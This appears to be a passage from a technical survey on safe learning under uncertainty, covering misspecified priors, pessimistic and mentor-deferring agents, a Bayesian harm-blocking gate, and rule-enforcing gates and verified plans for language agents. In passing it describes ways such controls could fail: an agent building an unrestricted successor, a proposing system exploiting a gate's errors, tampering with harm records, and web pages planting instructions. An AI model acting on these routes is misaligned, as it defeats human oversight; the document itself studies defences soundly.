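A different bound applies when the learner faces a population of environments, such as patients in a clinic. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the designer's prior and the true mix of patients differ by ε in total variation, the same algorithm's average risk under the two differs by at most ε, because each patient's risk lies between 0 and 1. For example, if the average risk is at most 1% under the prior and ε = 0.03, it is at most 4% under the true mix. An individual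 patient can still face a much higher risk.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, ask a related question about reward. They keep the true mix of environments fixed and change the prior inside the algorithm. For Thompson sampling over H steps, a prior that is wrong by ε in total variation changes the expected total reward by at most

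2H²·ε·B,

where B is the largest possible difference in average reward between two actions.

The wrong prior changes the distribution of actions by about 2ε at each step, so the chance that it affects a run of H steps is at most about 2Hε. If it does, the agent can lose up to B at each step, or BH in total. Multiplying this loss by the chance gives the factor H² in the bound. With B = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound for a run of 10 steps is 0.2, while the largest possible loss is 10. For a run of 500 steps, the bound is 500, which is the largest possible loss. The researchers prove that the dependence on H² is unavoidable for the worst priors.

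They also point out that not every Bayesian algorithm changes gradually with its prior. Suppose an algorithm always picks a certain action if the prior gives any weight to that action being best. Its behavior can change completely when the designer adds one very unlikely environment to the prior. A planner that guards against every environment with positive weight is just as sensitive. It avoids the δ/p problem because the size of the weights no longer matters, but a single far-fetched environment can stop it from acting.

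### A comparison of three priors

Mitta and colleagues tested how the prior affects safety during learning. An agent had to cross a narrow, slippery bridge on a 20 × 20 grid. The agent moved in the intended direction 96% of the time and in a random other direction the rest of the time. It could recognise unsafe cells up to two steps away but had to learn what its actions did.

Before each move, the agent uses its posterior to estimate the average m and the variance v of the risk over the next two steps. It allows an action only if

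m + √( v·C/(1 − C) ) ≤ the risk limit,

where C is the confidence it requires. Suppose the average risk is 0.4% and its standard deviation is 0.3%. With C = 0.8 the left side is 1.0%, so the action just passes a 1% limit. With C = 0.9 it is 1.3%, and the action fails. The required confidence falls as the agent revisits a state. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest average risk.

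With a 1% limit, the average results over ten runs were:

| Prior | Initial belief that a move goes as intended | Episodes | Successful crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 20% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weakly informative | 75% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 96% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |

The agent with the accurate prior failed in about 3% of episodes. This is consistent with the 1% limit, because the limit applies to each decision and covers only the next two steps, while a crossing takes at least 22. With a lower limit of 0.33%, the agent failed only 1.1 times.

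The weakly informative prior was wrong but safer because it exaggerated the danger. It put the chance of slipping into a particular neighbouring cell at 6.25% instead of 1%, so the agent stayed farther from the edge. The uninformative prior exaggerated the danger even more, yet it led to far more failures. Near an unsafe cell, no action passed the safety test, and the agent could not tell which was least risky, so it picked one at random. If that action caused no harm, the agent then rated it the safest and repeated it on every visit. In one run, it kept choosing to stay in the same cell, so it left only when it slipped.

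The weakly informative prior lost its advantage in a version with diagonal moves. With that prior, the agent failed 14.5 times and crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes, compared with 15.4 failures and 391.7 crossings with the accurate prior. A pessimistic prior is therefore not reliably safer, and its effect depends on which actions the agent still considers acceptable.

### When more data removes the protection

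All three priors for the bridge gave some weight to the true slip rate, so more data could correct them. If a prior gives no weight to the true model, more data can make the learner confident in a wrong one.

Suppose the designer assumes that a rover's slip rate is constant and is either 5% or 10%. In fact, the rover slips on 30% of moves on wet days, which make up a quarter of all days, and never slips on dry days. The overall rate is 7.5%. If 5,000 moves include 375 slips, the odds in favour of the 10% rate have changed by a factor of

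(0.10/0.05)³⁷⁵ · (0.90/0.95)⁴⁶²⁵ ≈ 19,000.

The learner started with equal weights and is now almost certain that the slip rate is 10%, but on wet days the rate is 30%. The odds can vary widely between runs because 5% and 10% fit the data almost equally well, though in the long run the posterior settles on 10%. If 24% of days were wet instead of 25%, it would settle on 5%, one sixth of the wet-day rate.

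Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the models closest to the truth among those the prior allows. The closest models are those with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a model predicts each observation, on average, than the truth does. Calculated from the overall frequency of slips, the divergence is about 0.0038 for the 10% rate and 0.0057 for the 5% rate. It does not account for which error is more dangerous.

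A broader prior over constant rates doesn't help. With a uniform prior over all slip rates, the 99% upper limit is about 22% after 3 slips in 40 moves, but only 8.4% after 375 slips in 5,000. A planner that guards against every rate up to this limit is less prepared for a wet day after 5,000 moves than after 40. The methods that use risk measures have the same weakness. Song and colleagues prove that for a fixed α the caution built into their estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. This shrinkage is desirable if the only problem is a lack of data.

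The margin ψ in the method by Derman and colleagues stays fixed, but it has to be at least 0.45 to include a wet-day slip rate of 30% when the posterior average is 7.5%.

The error matters mainly for hard safety limits. For example, a learner might estimate a 19% chance of slipping on a route with two exposed moves, when the true chance is 51% on wet days and zero on dry days. If the average over all days is about 13%, the route meets a 19% limit on average risk but exceeds a 19% daily limit whenever it is wet.

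The data do contain evidence of the mistake. If the rover makes 50 moves a day, a typical wet day has 15 slips. If the slip rate were a constant 10%, the chance of at least 15 slips would be less than 1 in 10,000. But Bayesian updating only compares the listed models with one another, so it doesn't reveal that they all fit badly. A separate test of the model could detect this, but only after the rover has driven on a wet day.

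### Hypotheses that leave some things open

One answer is to let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. For example, one hypothesis might be that the slip rate is at most 30% each day, with no assumption about how it varies from day to day. This set includes the true pattern of wet and dry days, even if the designer never thought of weather. The planner then chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler developed this decision rule in economics in 1989.

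Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in a series of essays in 2020, extends this approach to agents that learn. The designer assigns weights to several hypotheses, each a set of probability distributions, and the agent scores a policy by the weighted sum of its worst-case results under each hypothesis. The truth only needs to belong to at least one of these sets, so the prior doesn't have to include a single distribution that matches it.

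If an agent plans for the worst case over a set of distributions and simply updates each one by Bayes' rule, the worst case can change and lead the agent to abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. One is the probability the distribution gave to the observations so far, and the other is the reward expected in situations that did not occur. The agent therefore continues to rank plans as it did at the start.

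This protection can sacrifice a lot of reward. If a slip on the shortcut loses 100 points and the slip rate may reach 30%, the shortcut has a worst-case value of −20 points. The rover therefore takes the detour every day, although the shortcut would safely earn 10 points on three days out of four. If the rover can observe the weather, it would do better with a model that includes it. Worst cases are also difficult to compute over large sets. Results about learning to act well generally require that early mistakes are not permanent.

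The designer still has to choose the sets and their weights. A set that limits wet-day slips to 30% excludes the true environment if they can reach 40%. A version of the δ/p bound also applies here. If the weighted sum of the worst-case risks is at most δ, the risk in any environment that belongs to a hypothesis of weight p is at most δ/p. The designer no longer needs to give weight to the exact environment, but must give a hypothesis that contains it enough weight for the bound to be useful.

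## Pessimistic agents and asking a mentor

An agent can avoid leaving out the true environment by using a prior that covers every environment a computer program could simulate. The usual choice, called a universal prior, gives an environment a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ if its shortest program is k bits long. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI maximises expected reward under this prior.

With a universal prior, the designer doesn't have to assume anything about smoothness, noise or dynamics, and the environment may change over time and contain traps. The true environment must still have positive weight in the prior (a "grain of truth"), but every computable environment does. Such a broad prior doesn't determine which untried actions are fatal, so the learner must either try them or get the information from someone else.

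### Why a learner that is optimal everywhere must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study learners that eventually act optimally in every computable environment. This standard is lenient because it compares the learner only with the best policy from wherever it has ended up. A learner stuck in a trap where every action earns nothing meets the standard.

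Even so, such a learner must try every plan again and again. Suppose it drives off a ledge three times and then never again. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after a fourth attempt. By the two-environment argument, the learner never makes the fourth attempt in that environment either, so it never becomes optimal there. The proof assumes that the true environment doesn't offer almost the maximum reward forever, because then the learner would have nothing to gain by exploring.

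Now suppose the learner keeps getting opportunities to try a plan that has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying it. After 5,000 attempts, its chance of survival is at most 0.7%, and with unlimited attempts it falls to zero. So with probability 1, the learner either is destroyed or permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues regard that loss as incapacitation for a capable agent in the real world.

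AIXI can avoid this fate because it sometimes stops exploring. In one example, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the prior assigns a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, so it is worth the risk. If an attempt at step 100 fails, the probability that action 1 will never give a reward rises to 99%. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying action 1, even if it would have given a reward from step 101. Whether AIXI avoids a trap in this way or enters it depends on its prior.

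The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, and Mentee outperformed a weak mentor in a simple simulation with traps. But when Mentee acts by itself, it maximises expected reward, so it may still take a new risk that looks worthwhile on average.

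### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent cautious when it acts alone too. At each step, their agent works as follows:

1. It ranks the possible environments by posterior probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total exceeds β. If the probabilities are 60%, 30%, 6% and 4% and β = 0.95, it keeps the first three.
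2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case value over the environments it has kept.
3. It draws one environment and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how well that mentor would do in that environment.
4. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

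1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ. The constant c_E compares this weight with that of a "doomed copy" of μ, which behaves like μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The two environments predict the same observations until E happens, so data from before E cannot change the ratio of their weights.

While the agent keeps the doomed copy in its set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses a different action or, if every action has a worst-case value of zero, calls the mentor. The copy can drop out of the set only if the posterior weight of the true environment falls far below its prior value. The chance that this weight ever falls to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c, which gives the bound. The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even think of it, but the prior must contain the doomed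 copy. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every environment within certain limits on computing time and memory, and by considering only events that a program can detect within similar limits.

Like the δ/p bound for Bayesian guarantees, this bound divides by the prior weight of the true environment, w(μ). If w(μ) = 0.01 and c_E = 0.001, limiting the risk to 1% requires 1 − β to be at most one in ten million. Under a universal prior, an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. With a weight that small, the agent would have to plan for almost every environment that fits its data, and might hardly ever act by itself.

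Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor can act first for a long period, which may give the truth a large weight before the agent takes over. This helps with w(μ) but not with c_E. In the example, 1 − β could never exceed about 0.00001, however much the agent had learned from the mentor. The reply also assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the true environment has some weight. If it has none, neither does its doomed copy, and the theorem gives no protection.

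A pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run, for any β. For harder tasks, they argue informally that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that an agent with β = 0.99 could exploit these. Their performance results hold only in the limit, and they don't estimate how long learning takes.

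### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an agent similarly cautious by giving it a prior that allows a reward of −L, where L is large, even though the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After earning good rewards for a while, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and believes it could lose a lot.

Suppose L = 999 and the agent assigns probability p to receiving −999 forever. The value of its best plan is then at most 1 − 1,000p, which reaches −1 when p is only 0.2%. The agent lets a mentor choose the next action whenever this value is −1 or lower. At random times it also hands over to a mentor for a longer period, to learn what mentors can achieve. Such a period starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.

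The safety theorem guarantees that the agent never triggers an event E before a mentor does if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C).

K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise E from the record of actions and observations, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on E. If K(E) + C = 20, L must be about a million, and each extra bit doubles it. The proof again uses doomed copies, which are programs in the universal prior that reproduce everything seen so far and then give −L forever once E occurs. If E is simple, these programs are short and keep enough weight to bring the value down to −1.

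A single precedent doesn't necessarily free the agent to trigger E. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, mentors must cause the first 36 occurrences. When a mentor triggers E for the first time, the agent immediately yields to a mentor, who could shut it down.

The performance theorem compares the agent with the best of its mentors, ignoring any that the agent is very unlikely to consult. For every ε > 0, the number of the first T steps on which the agent's prospects are worse than that mentor's by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). As in the two papers just described, the comparison starts from the agent's current position, so it doesn't count opportunities the agent has already destroyed.

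The weight of the truth enters through its logarithm, ln(1/w(μ)), which is much milder than dividing by it. The expected number of safety handovers is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)).

For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the logarithm is 693. With L = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 69 million steps.

If the true environment has no weight in the prior, this limit becomes infinite and the performance guarantee disappears, so the agent may keep calling a mentor forever. The safety guarantee still holds, because its proof relies only on the doomed copies of what the agent has seen, not on the true environment. This makes it more robust than the earlier pessimistic agent's guarantee, provided that the agent uses a universal prior. A practical approximation that leaves out the doomed copies would lose the protection.

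### A safety check based on the most worrying plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies pessimism in a gate that allows or blocks each action another system proposes. The gate considers many theories of the world, each with a posterior probability and an estimate of the chance of harm. The average of these estimates could be low even when the correct theory's estimate is high, while using the highest estimate would let far-fetched theories block almost every action.

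The gate therefore takes the highest estimate among the sufficiently plausible theories. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. For example:

| Posterior probability of the theory | Estimated chance of harm | Kept if α = 0.1 | Kept if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | Yes | Yes |
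| 30% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| 9% | 40% | No | Yes |
| 1% | 90% | No | No |

The gate's estimate of the chance of harm is 2% with α = 0.1 and 40% with α = 0.05. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true chance of harm, at any step and for any action. If the true theory starts with a weight of 0.001 and δ = 0.05, α must be less than 0.00005. If it starts with a weight of zero, no α satisfies the condition, and the gate may give a harmful action a low estimate and approve it.

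The gate was tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden string of ten bits determined the average reward of each arm, and the agent began by treating all 1,024 possible strings as equally likely. A reward above a certain level made the machine explode, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. Each run lasted at most 25 steps.

With α close to 0, the gate blocked nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a gate that averaged the theories, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. With δ = 0.05, the theorem again requires an α below about 0.00005, at the very cautious end of the range. The experiment therefore shows that meeting the proven guarantee can sacrifice a lot of reward even when the true theory is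 on the list, but it doesn't test what happens when the true theory is missing.

Even a gate given the true chance of harm let many explosions happen when it allowed actions with a risk of up to 10%, because a 10% risk at each step compounds to 93% over 25 steps.

The data may also record harm incorrectly. The theory "harm has occurred" and the theory "the system has recorded harm" make identical predictions until the recording fails. More data can't favour the correct theory before then, and a failure would count as evidence against it. With a small enough α, the gate probably keeps both theories as long as the recording works. If the correct theory treats tampering with the records as harm, the gate can block the first attempt to tamper.

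### Asking a mentor without a prior over environments

A learner that asks for help can also work without a prior over environments. In their 2024 work on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that sees one input at a time and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of these chances for the actions taken. The agent never observes these chances, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

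To use an answer in a new situation, the agent needs some link between situations. Let s(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe on input x, and let π(x) be the mentor's action. The paper assumes local generalization, which requires for every pair of inputs x and x′ that

|s(x, π(x)) − s(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the difference between following the mentor's advice for x and using the advice for x′ instead. Suppose a driving instructor brakes when an obstacle is 30 metres away but not when it is 31 metres away. The condition requires that not braking at 30 metres makes little difference to safety.

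Local generalization, unlike the Lipschitz condition, doesn't limit how much safety can change between two inputs if the mentor would do the same thing in both, because the left side of its inequality is then zero. If the mentor always acts optimally, the Lipschitz condition implies local generalization, though the constant may be twice as large. Both conditions can fail where an action suddenly becomes unsafe. If a bridge holds exactly 10 tonnes, a mentor may cross it with 10 tonnes but refuse with slightly more. Crossing with the heavier load would be fatal however small the excess, so no finite L works.

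The agent doesn't have to know L, although some valid L must exist. SafeOpt uses L to decide how far it may step. The agent here instead uses a distance limit that shrinks as the planned run gets longer, so for any given L, the limit is small enough if the planned run is long enough.

### How often the agent must ask

Local generalization alone isn't enough to keep an agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the fraction of steps on which an agent asks its mentor for help approaches zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long enough run, even though the mentor never would.

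The construction divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and a fair coin flip determines which one is safe. An answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose L = 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it must guess there. Each wrong guess has an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe, so after about 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

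The result improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could learn. The paper measures learnability by the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an ideal learner may have to make before it predicts the policy perfectly. The paper also covers classes with a finite VC dimension if the inputs are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of two actions.

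The algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight. It asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. At each step, it picks a policy according to the weights. Before it takes the action that policy recommends, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action on a nearby input. If not, it asks the mentor.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits how much risk each one adds. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a run of a million steps with one-dimensional inputs has about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most 0.0001·L to the risk, so the total extra risk compared with the mentor is at most about 0.01·L. The agent asks the mentor a question about 100,000 times. As the run gets longer, the extra risk and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks both approach zero.

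The algorithm works the same way whatever L is, but an engineer who doesn't know L can't calculate the risk of a particular run. If L = 100, the limit on the extra risk is 1, which guarantees nothing, and the run would have to be a million times longer to bring the limit back to 0.01. With ten-dimensional inputs, the agent asks about 720,000 questions in a million steps, and the limit is about 0.5·L.

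### When actions have lasting effects

The 2024 model compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs. This is too generous if an early mistake leads the agent somewhere the mentor would never have gone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same starting state. Its setting has no resets, and some mistakes may be permanent.

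Local generalization here applies to the effects of actions. If the agent borrows the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the possible next states must differ between the two states by at most L times the distance between them. Borrowing an action then has a small chance of sending the agent somewhere different. One such departure could lose all the reward in the rest of the run, so the lost reward can be about T times the total chance of a departure. This chance shrinks fast enough for the average loss per step to approach zero.

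Over T steps in n dimensions, the total loss and the number of questions each grow at most like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 10 and a million steps, the formula gives about 530,000 for each. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly linear growth is a weakness, and suggest starting from existing data so that the agent asks fewer questions. The agent must also observe the full state and measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

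*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an earlier guarantee for environments with traps. It returns to a Bayesian prior, this time over a finite list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a finite-state environment and an advisor's policy. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state must choose a best long-term action with probability greater than some ε.

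The agent periodically draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never takes unsafe ones. Otherwise the agent lets the advisor choose. The agent can therefore learn from an unreliable but safe advisor and approach the best possible reward, whereas most of the other guarantees are only that the agent will match the mentor.

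Kosoy's bound on the average loss shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), so halving it requires a planning horizon 16 times as long. The bound also grows with the number of hypotheses N, roughly as N^1.5. If the true environment is not among them, all the remaining hypotheses may wrongly imply that the advisor would take a fatal action, and the agent may then take that action without asking.

### What the mentor must provide

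These methods replace detailed assumptions about the environment with assumptions about the mentor:

| Method | What the mentor must do | What the agent approaches or exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Never cause the harm | The mentor's prospects from the agent's current position |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Never cause the harm, for every mentor in the group | The best mentor's prospects from the agent's current position |
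| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Avoid catastrophe almost always and follow a learnable policy | The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe on the same inputs |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Follow a learnable policy | The mentor's total reward from the same starting state |
| Kosoy | Never enter a trap and sometimes choose a best action | The best possible reward |

This helps when a competent person already does the job safely, because the designer doesn't have to turn that person's knowledge into a Lipschitz constant or a norm bound. The mentor also doesn't have to recognise every danger, unlike a supervisor who only vetoes proposals. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may not be able to tell that a complicated sequence of actions is dangerous, but would never carry it out because it is so unfamiliar.

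A mentor's record also provides some direct evidence of safety, but only a long record can show that the risk is very low. After 10,000 similar decisions without a catastrophe, an engineer can be 95% confident that the risk per decision is below about 0.03%. A risk just under that limit would still make a catastrophe about 95% likely over the next 10,000 decisions. Plaut and colleagues argue that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

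A mentor who is safe on familiar tasks may not be competent when the agent asks for help. These agents ask mainly in unfamiliar situations, where the mentor may also have little experience. The agent may have created the situation itself. For example, an excellent pilot could take over an aircraft in a position that the pilot would never have put it in. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study whether mentors can remain safe after inheriting the effects of other policies' actions.

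The mentor must also be available, often for a long time. With γ = 0.99, the random handovers in Golden Handcuffs still take up about 70% of the agent's time around step one million, and about 26% around step one billion. In all these models, the mentor answers before anything else happens, which may be realistic for a surgeon standing beside a robot but not for a driver who has stopped watching the road.

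### Objections and replies

No computer can calculate a universal prior exactly. Cohen and Hutter limit computing time and memory, which makes the calculation possible in principle but still far too slow. Ebtekar and Cohen cite evidence that neural networks approximate this kind of reasoning, and suggest that existing training methods could be adapted. Bengio and colleagues propose training a network to estimate the posterior in advance. They list two open problems: how to correct for the network's errors, and how to stop the system that proposes actions from learning to exploit those errors.

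Slow learning is a harder problem for Golden Handcuffs than the T^(2/3+ε) rate suggests, because the full bound also grows with L². With L = 1,000, one term of the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. The agent may learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but no experiment has yet shown that. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will be needed to find out whether any value of L usefully balances safety and performance.

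The guarantee also depends on the harm being simple. A short program can recognise "the agent has opened valve 7", but recognising "the agent has said something that will slowly destroy a patient's trust" may take a very long one. The designer doesn't have to write that program, but must choose an L large enough for its length. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the constant C exists but don't calculate it, so the designer has to guess K(E) + C, as a SafeOpt user has to guess the norm bound B.

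Avoiding a simple event sometimes also prevents a more complicated one. If no mentor has ever sent a message outside the company, the agent won't be the first to do so, which rules out every harmful message to outsiders. But if mentors message outsiders every day, the guarantee must rely on the more complicated difference between harmful and harmless messages.

The rule that the agent may not be the first to cause any simple event also blocks good events, such as simple discoveries that are beyond its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen accept this limitation and suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe. They also acknowledge that the agent might build a successor without this restriction, and that a mentor who takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

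## Building known structure into a language agent's environment

Suppose a company wants a software agent never to write to outsiders. A Golden Handcuffs agent would avoid being the first to write to one if its L were large enough. An engineer can get the same result more simply by giving the agent a mail program that accepts only colleagues' addresses. The assumption that the agent cannot write to outsiders is still a structural prior, because people rely on it before any data arrive, but it is true because somebody built the program that way.

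Building known structure into the environment suits language agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as tool calls, file edits or messages. A tool is a program that the model can run, for example to look up a booking or make a payment. Tools are software, so engineers can rebuild them, unlike the physics of a drone or the nerves of a patient.

### What is missing on a live system

The drone's state could be listed briefly as position, velocity, tilt and rotation, but nobody has such a list for an agent on a live system. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang et al., 2026) describes an agent whose single request to a web service launches background jobs, calls external services, writes files and changes a database. The outcome depends on the contents and settings of all these systems, many of which the agent may never see.

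There is also no natural distance between actions. Transfers to accounts 4417 and 4471 differ by two swapped digits, but one pays a supplier and the other a stranger. If distance were measured by spelling, the Lipschitz constant would have to be so large that a learner could never go beyond the seed actions it started with.

Many effects also depend on other people's systems. If an agent cancels an order, the supplier's rules determine whether there is a fee, and the supplier can change those rules overnight. The agent's owner also can't reset the supplier after a bad trial. Ang and colleagues contrast an agent that reads financial records to estimate revenue with one that also corrects the records and files the tax return. Mistakes by the second agent can lead to a penalty, not just a wrong answer.

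### Assumptions that an engineer can make true

Several classical assumptions have an engineered counterpart:

| Classical assumption | Engineered counterpart | What still has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Safe seed set | Read-only tools and actions approved in advance | These tools and actions do no harm |
| Known dynamics | Tool contracts | Each tool does what its contract states, and nothing else that matters |
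| A way back to a safe state | Isolated copies and rollback | Nothing leaves the copy before someone approves it |
| A measurable safety function | Rules that a program can check | The rules cover the harm in question |

Smoothness is not in the table, because an engineer cannot make similar commands have similar effects.

Read-only tools are a natural seed set, but they can still cause some harms. A web search changes nothing in the company's database, but it sends the search terms to another company. A page the agent reads may also contain instructions that influence its later actions.

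A tool contract has a precondition, which must hold before the tool runs, and a postcondition, which the tool guarantees afterwards. A payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number. The contract limits what the next state can be, as the equation x′ = x + b·u does.

An isolated copy lets the agent try changes that would be dangerous on the original. If the result is bad, the engineer discards the copy. Individual databases have supported this for decades, but Ang and colleagues point out that today's computing systems don't support it across components. For example, restoring a database does not recall an email the agent has sent. An engineer can hold outgoing emails in a queue until the run has passed inspection, but this fails if the agent needs a reply to continue.

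A copy also goes out of date. Suppose the agent copies a booking system at 9:00 and finishes its changes at 9:20, but a customer books the last seat at 9:10. A plan that was safe in the copy may now double-book that seat. Rolling the real system back to 9:00 would also erase the customer's booking.

### What a gate can enforce

A gate checks each proposed action before it takes effect and allows, blocks or replaces it. Gates are the counterpart of the shields used in robotics. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies which rules a gate can enforce, using an assistant that sends email and transfers money for its user. The assistant has three rules:

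1. Never email private data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
2. Never transfer more than a set total to any one recipient in a day.
3. Send nothing after the user has revoked access.

The gate works from the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and the answers to fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text contains private data. Ray requires that the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. Ray also requires that the gate never block or change any of the agent's proposals if all of them comply.

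Ray proves that if the answers are always right, a gate can do this for exactly the rules that meet two conditions. Every violation must happen at a definite point and be impossible to undo. The gate must also be able to tell from its stored record whether the history so far is acceptable.

In one direction of the proof, a gate that can recognise acceptable histories blocks any action that would make the history unacceptable and allows the rest. In the other direction, the histories that a successful gate leaves unchanged are exactly the acceptable ones, so the gate itself is a program that recognises them.

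The spending cap meets both conditions. Suppose the cap is 1,000 and the assistant has already sent a recipient 900 today. A transfer of 200 would break the rule at once, and no later action could undo the violation. The gate needs only a running total for each recipient and day, plus a trusted clock, to detect this. It would block the 200 but allow 100. The gate enforces the rule exactly as written, so an assistant could still send 1,000 to each of 50 recipients.

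The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. A gate that blocks a payment may be interfering with a compliant run, because the confirmation might still have come. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation comes, it cannot take the money back. A system that held the payment in a queue until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule.

In this theory, blocking is always safe because a blocked action has no outside effect, so it can always serve as a seed action. This works for rules that forbid actions, but not where doing nothing is dangerous, as in the drifting system that had to be pushed back from its limit. For example, a gate cannot make an assistant renew an insurance policy before it lapses.

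A rule can also contain a mistake that keeps it from ever blocking anything. Ray shows that no program can detect this in general if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. A program can always detect it for caps and revocation rules of a restricted form, whose counters only go up.

The private-data rule is different because no exact test for private data exists. A language model or another classifier has to judge each text, and it will sometimes be wrong, so the theorem guarantees only that the gate acts correctly on the classifier's answers. An engineer can avoid using a classifier by forbidding all email to unlisted recipients. The gate can enforce that rule exactly, but the rule also blocks harmless messages.

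### Soteria's contracts and verified plans

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine contracts, rules and a gate. For each domain, a language model translates the written policy and tool descriptions into formal rules and contracts, which the researchers then check by hand. This took a few hours per domain and produced between 24 and 41 rules. For each task, the system then works as follows:

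1. The model writes a plan, a kind of flowchart of tool calls with a condition on each branch.
2. An automated verifier checks that every call satisfies its tool's precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path obeys the rules. If a check fails, the model gets the reason and revises the plan, up to eight times.
3. The agent carries out the task with the plan as a guide, though it may depart from it.
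4. A monitor checks each call before it runs and blocks it if it would break a contract or rule. The agent can then look in the plan for another route.

One airline rule requires the agent, before cancelling a booking, to check that none of its flights has departed. If a plan checks only that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the verifier finds the missing step before the agent has acted on any booking. Verification also helps with rules that blocking cannot enforce, such as a requirement to read a file back after writing to it, because the verifier can require this step on every path to completion.

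He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 43 from Toolathlon, a collection of long tasks with files and documents. With Soteria, none of the models violated a rule. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 44 of the 50 airline tasks without a violation when it used Soteria, compared with 26 when it had no protection.

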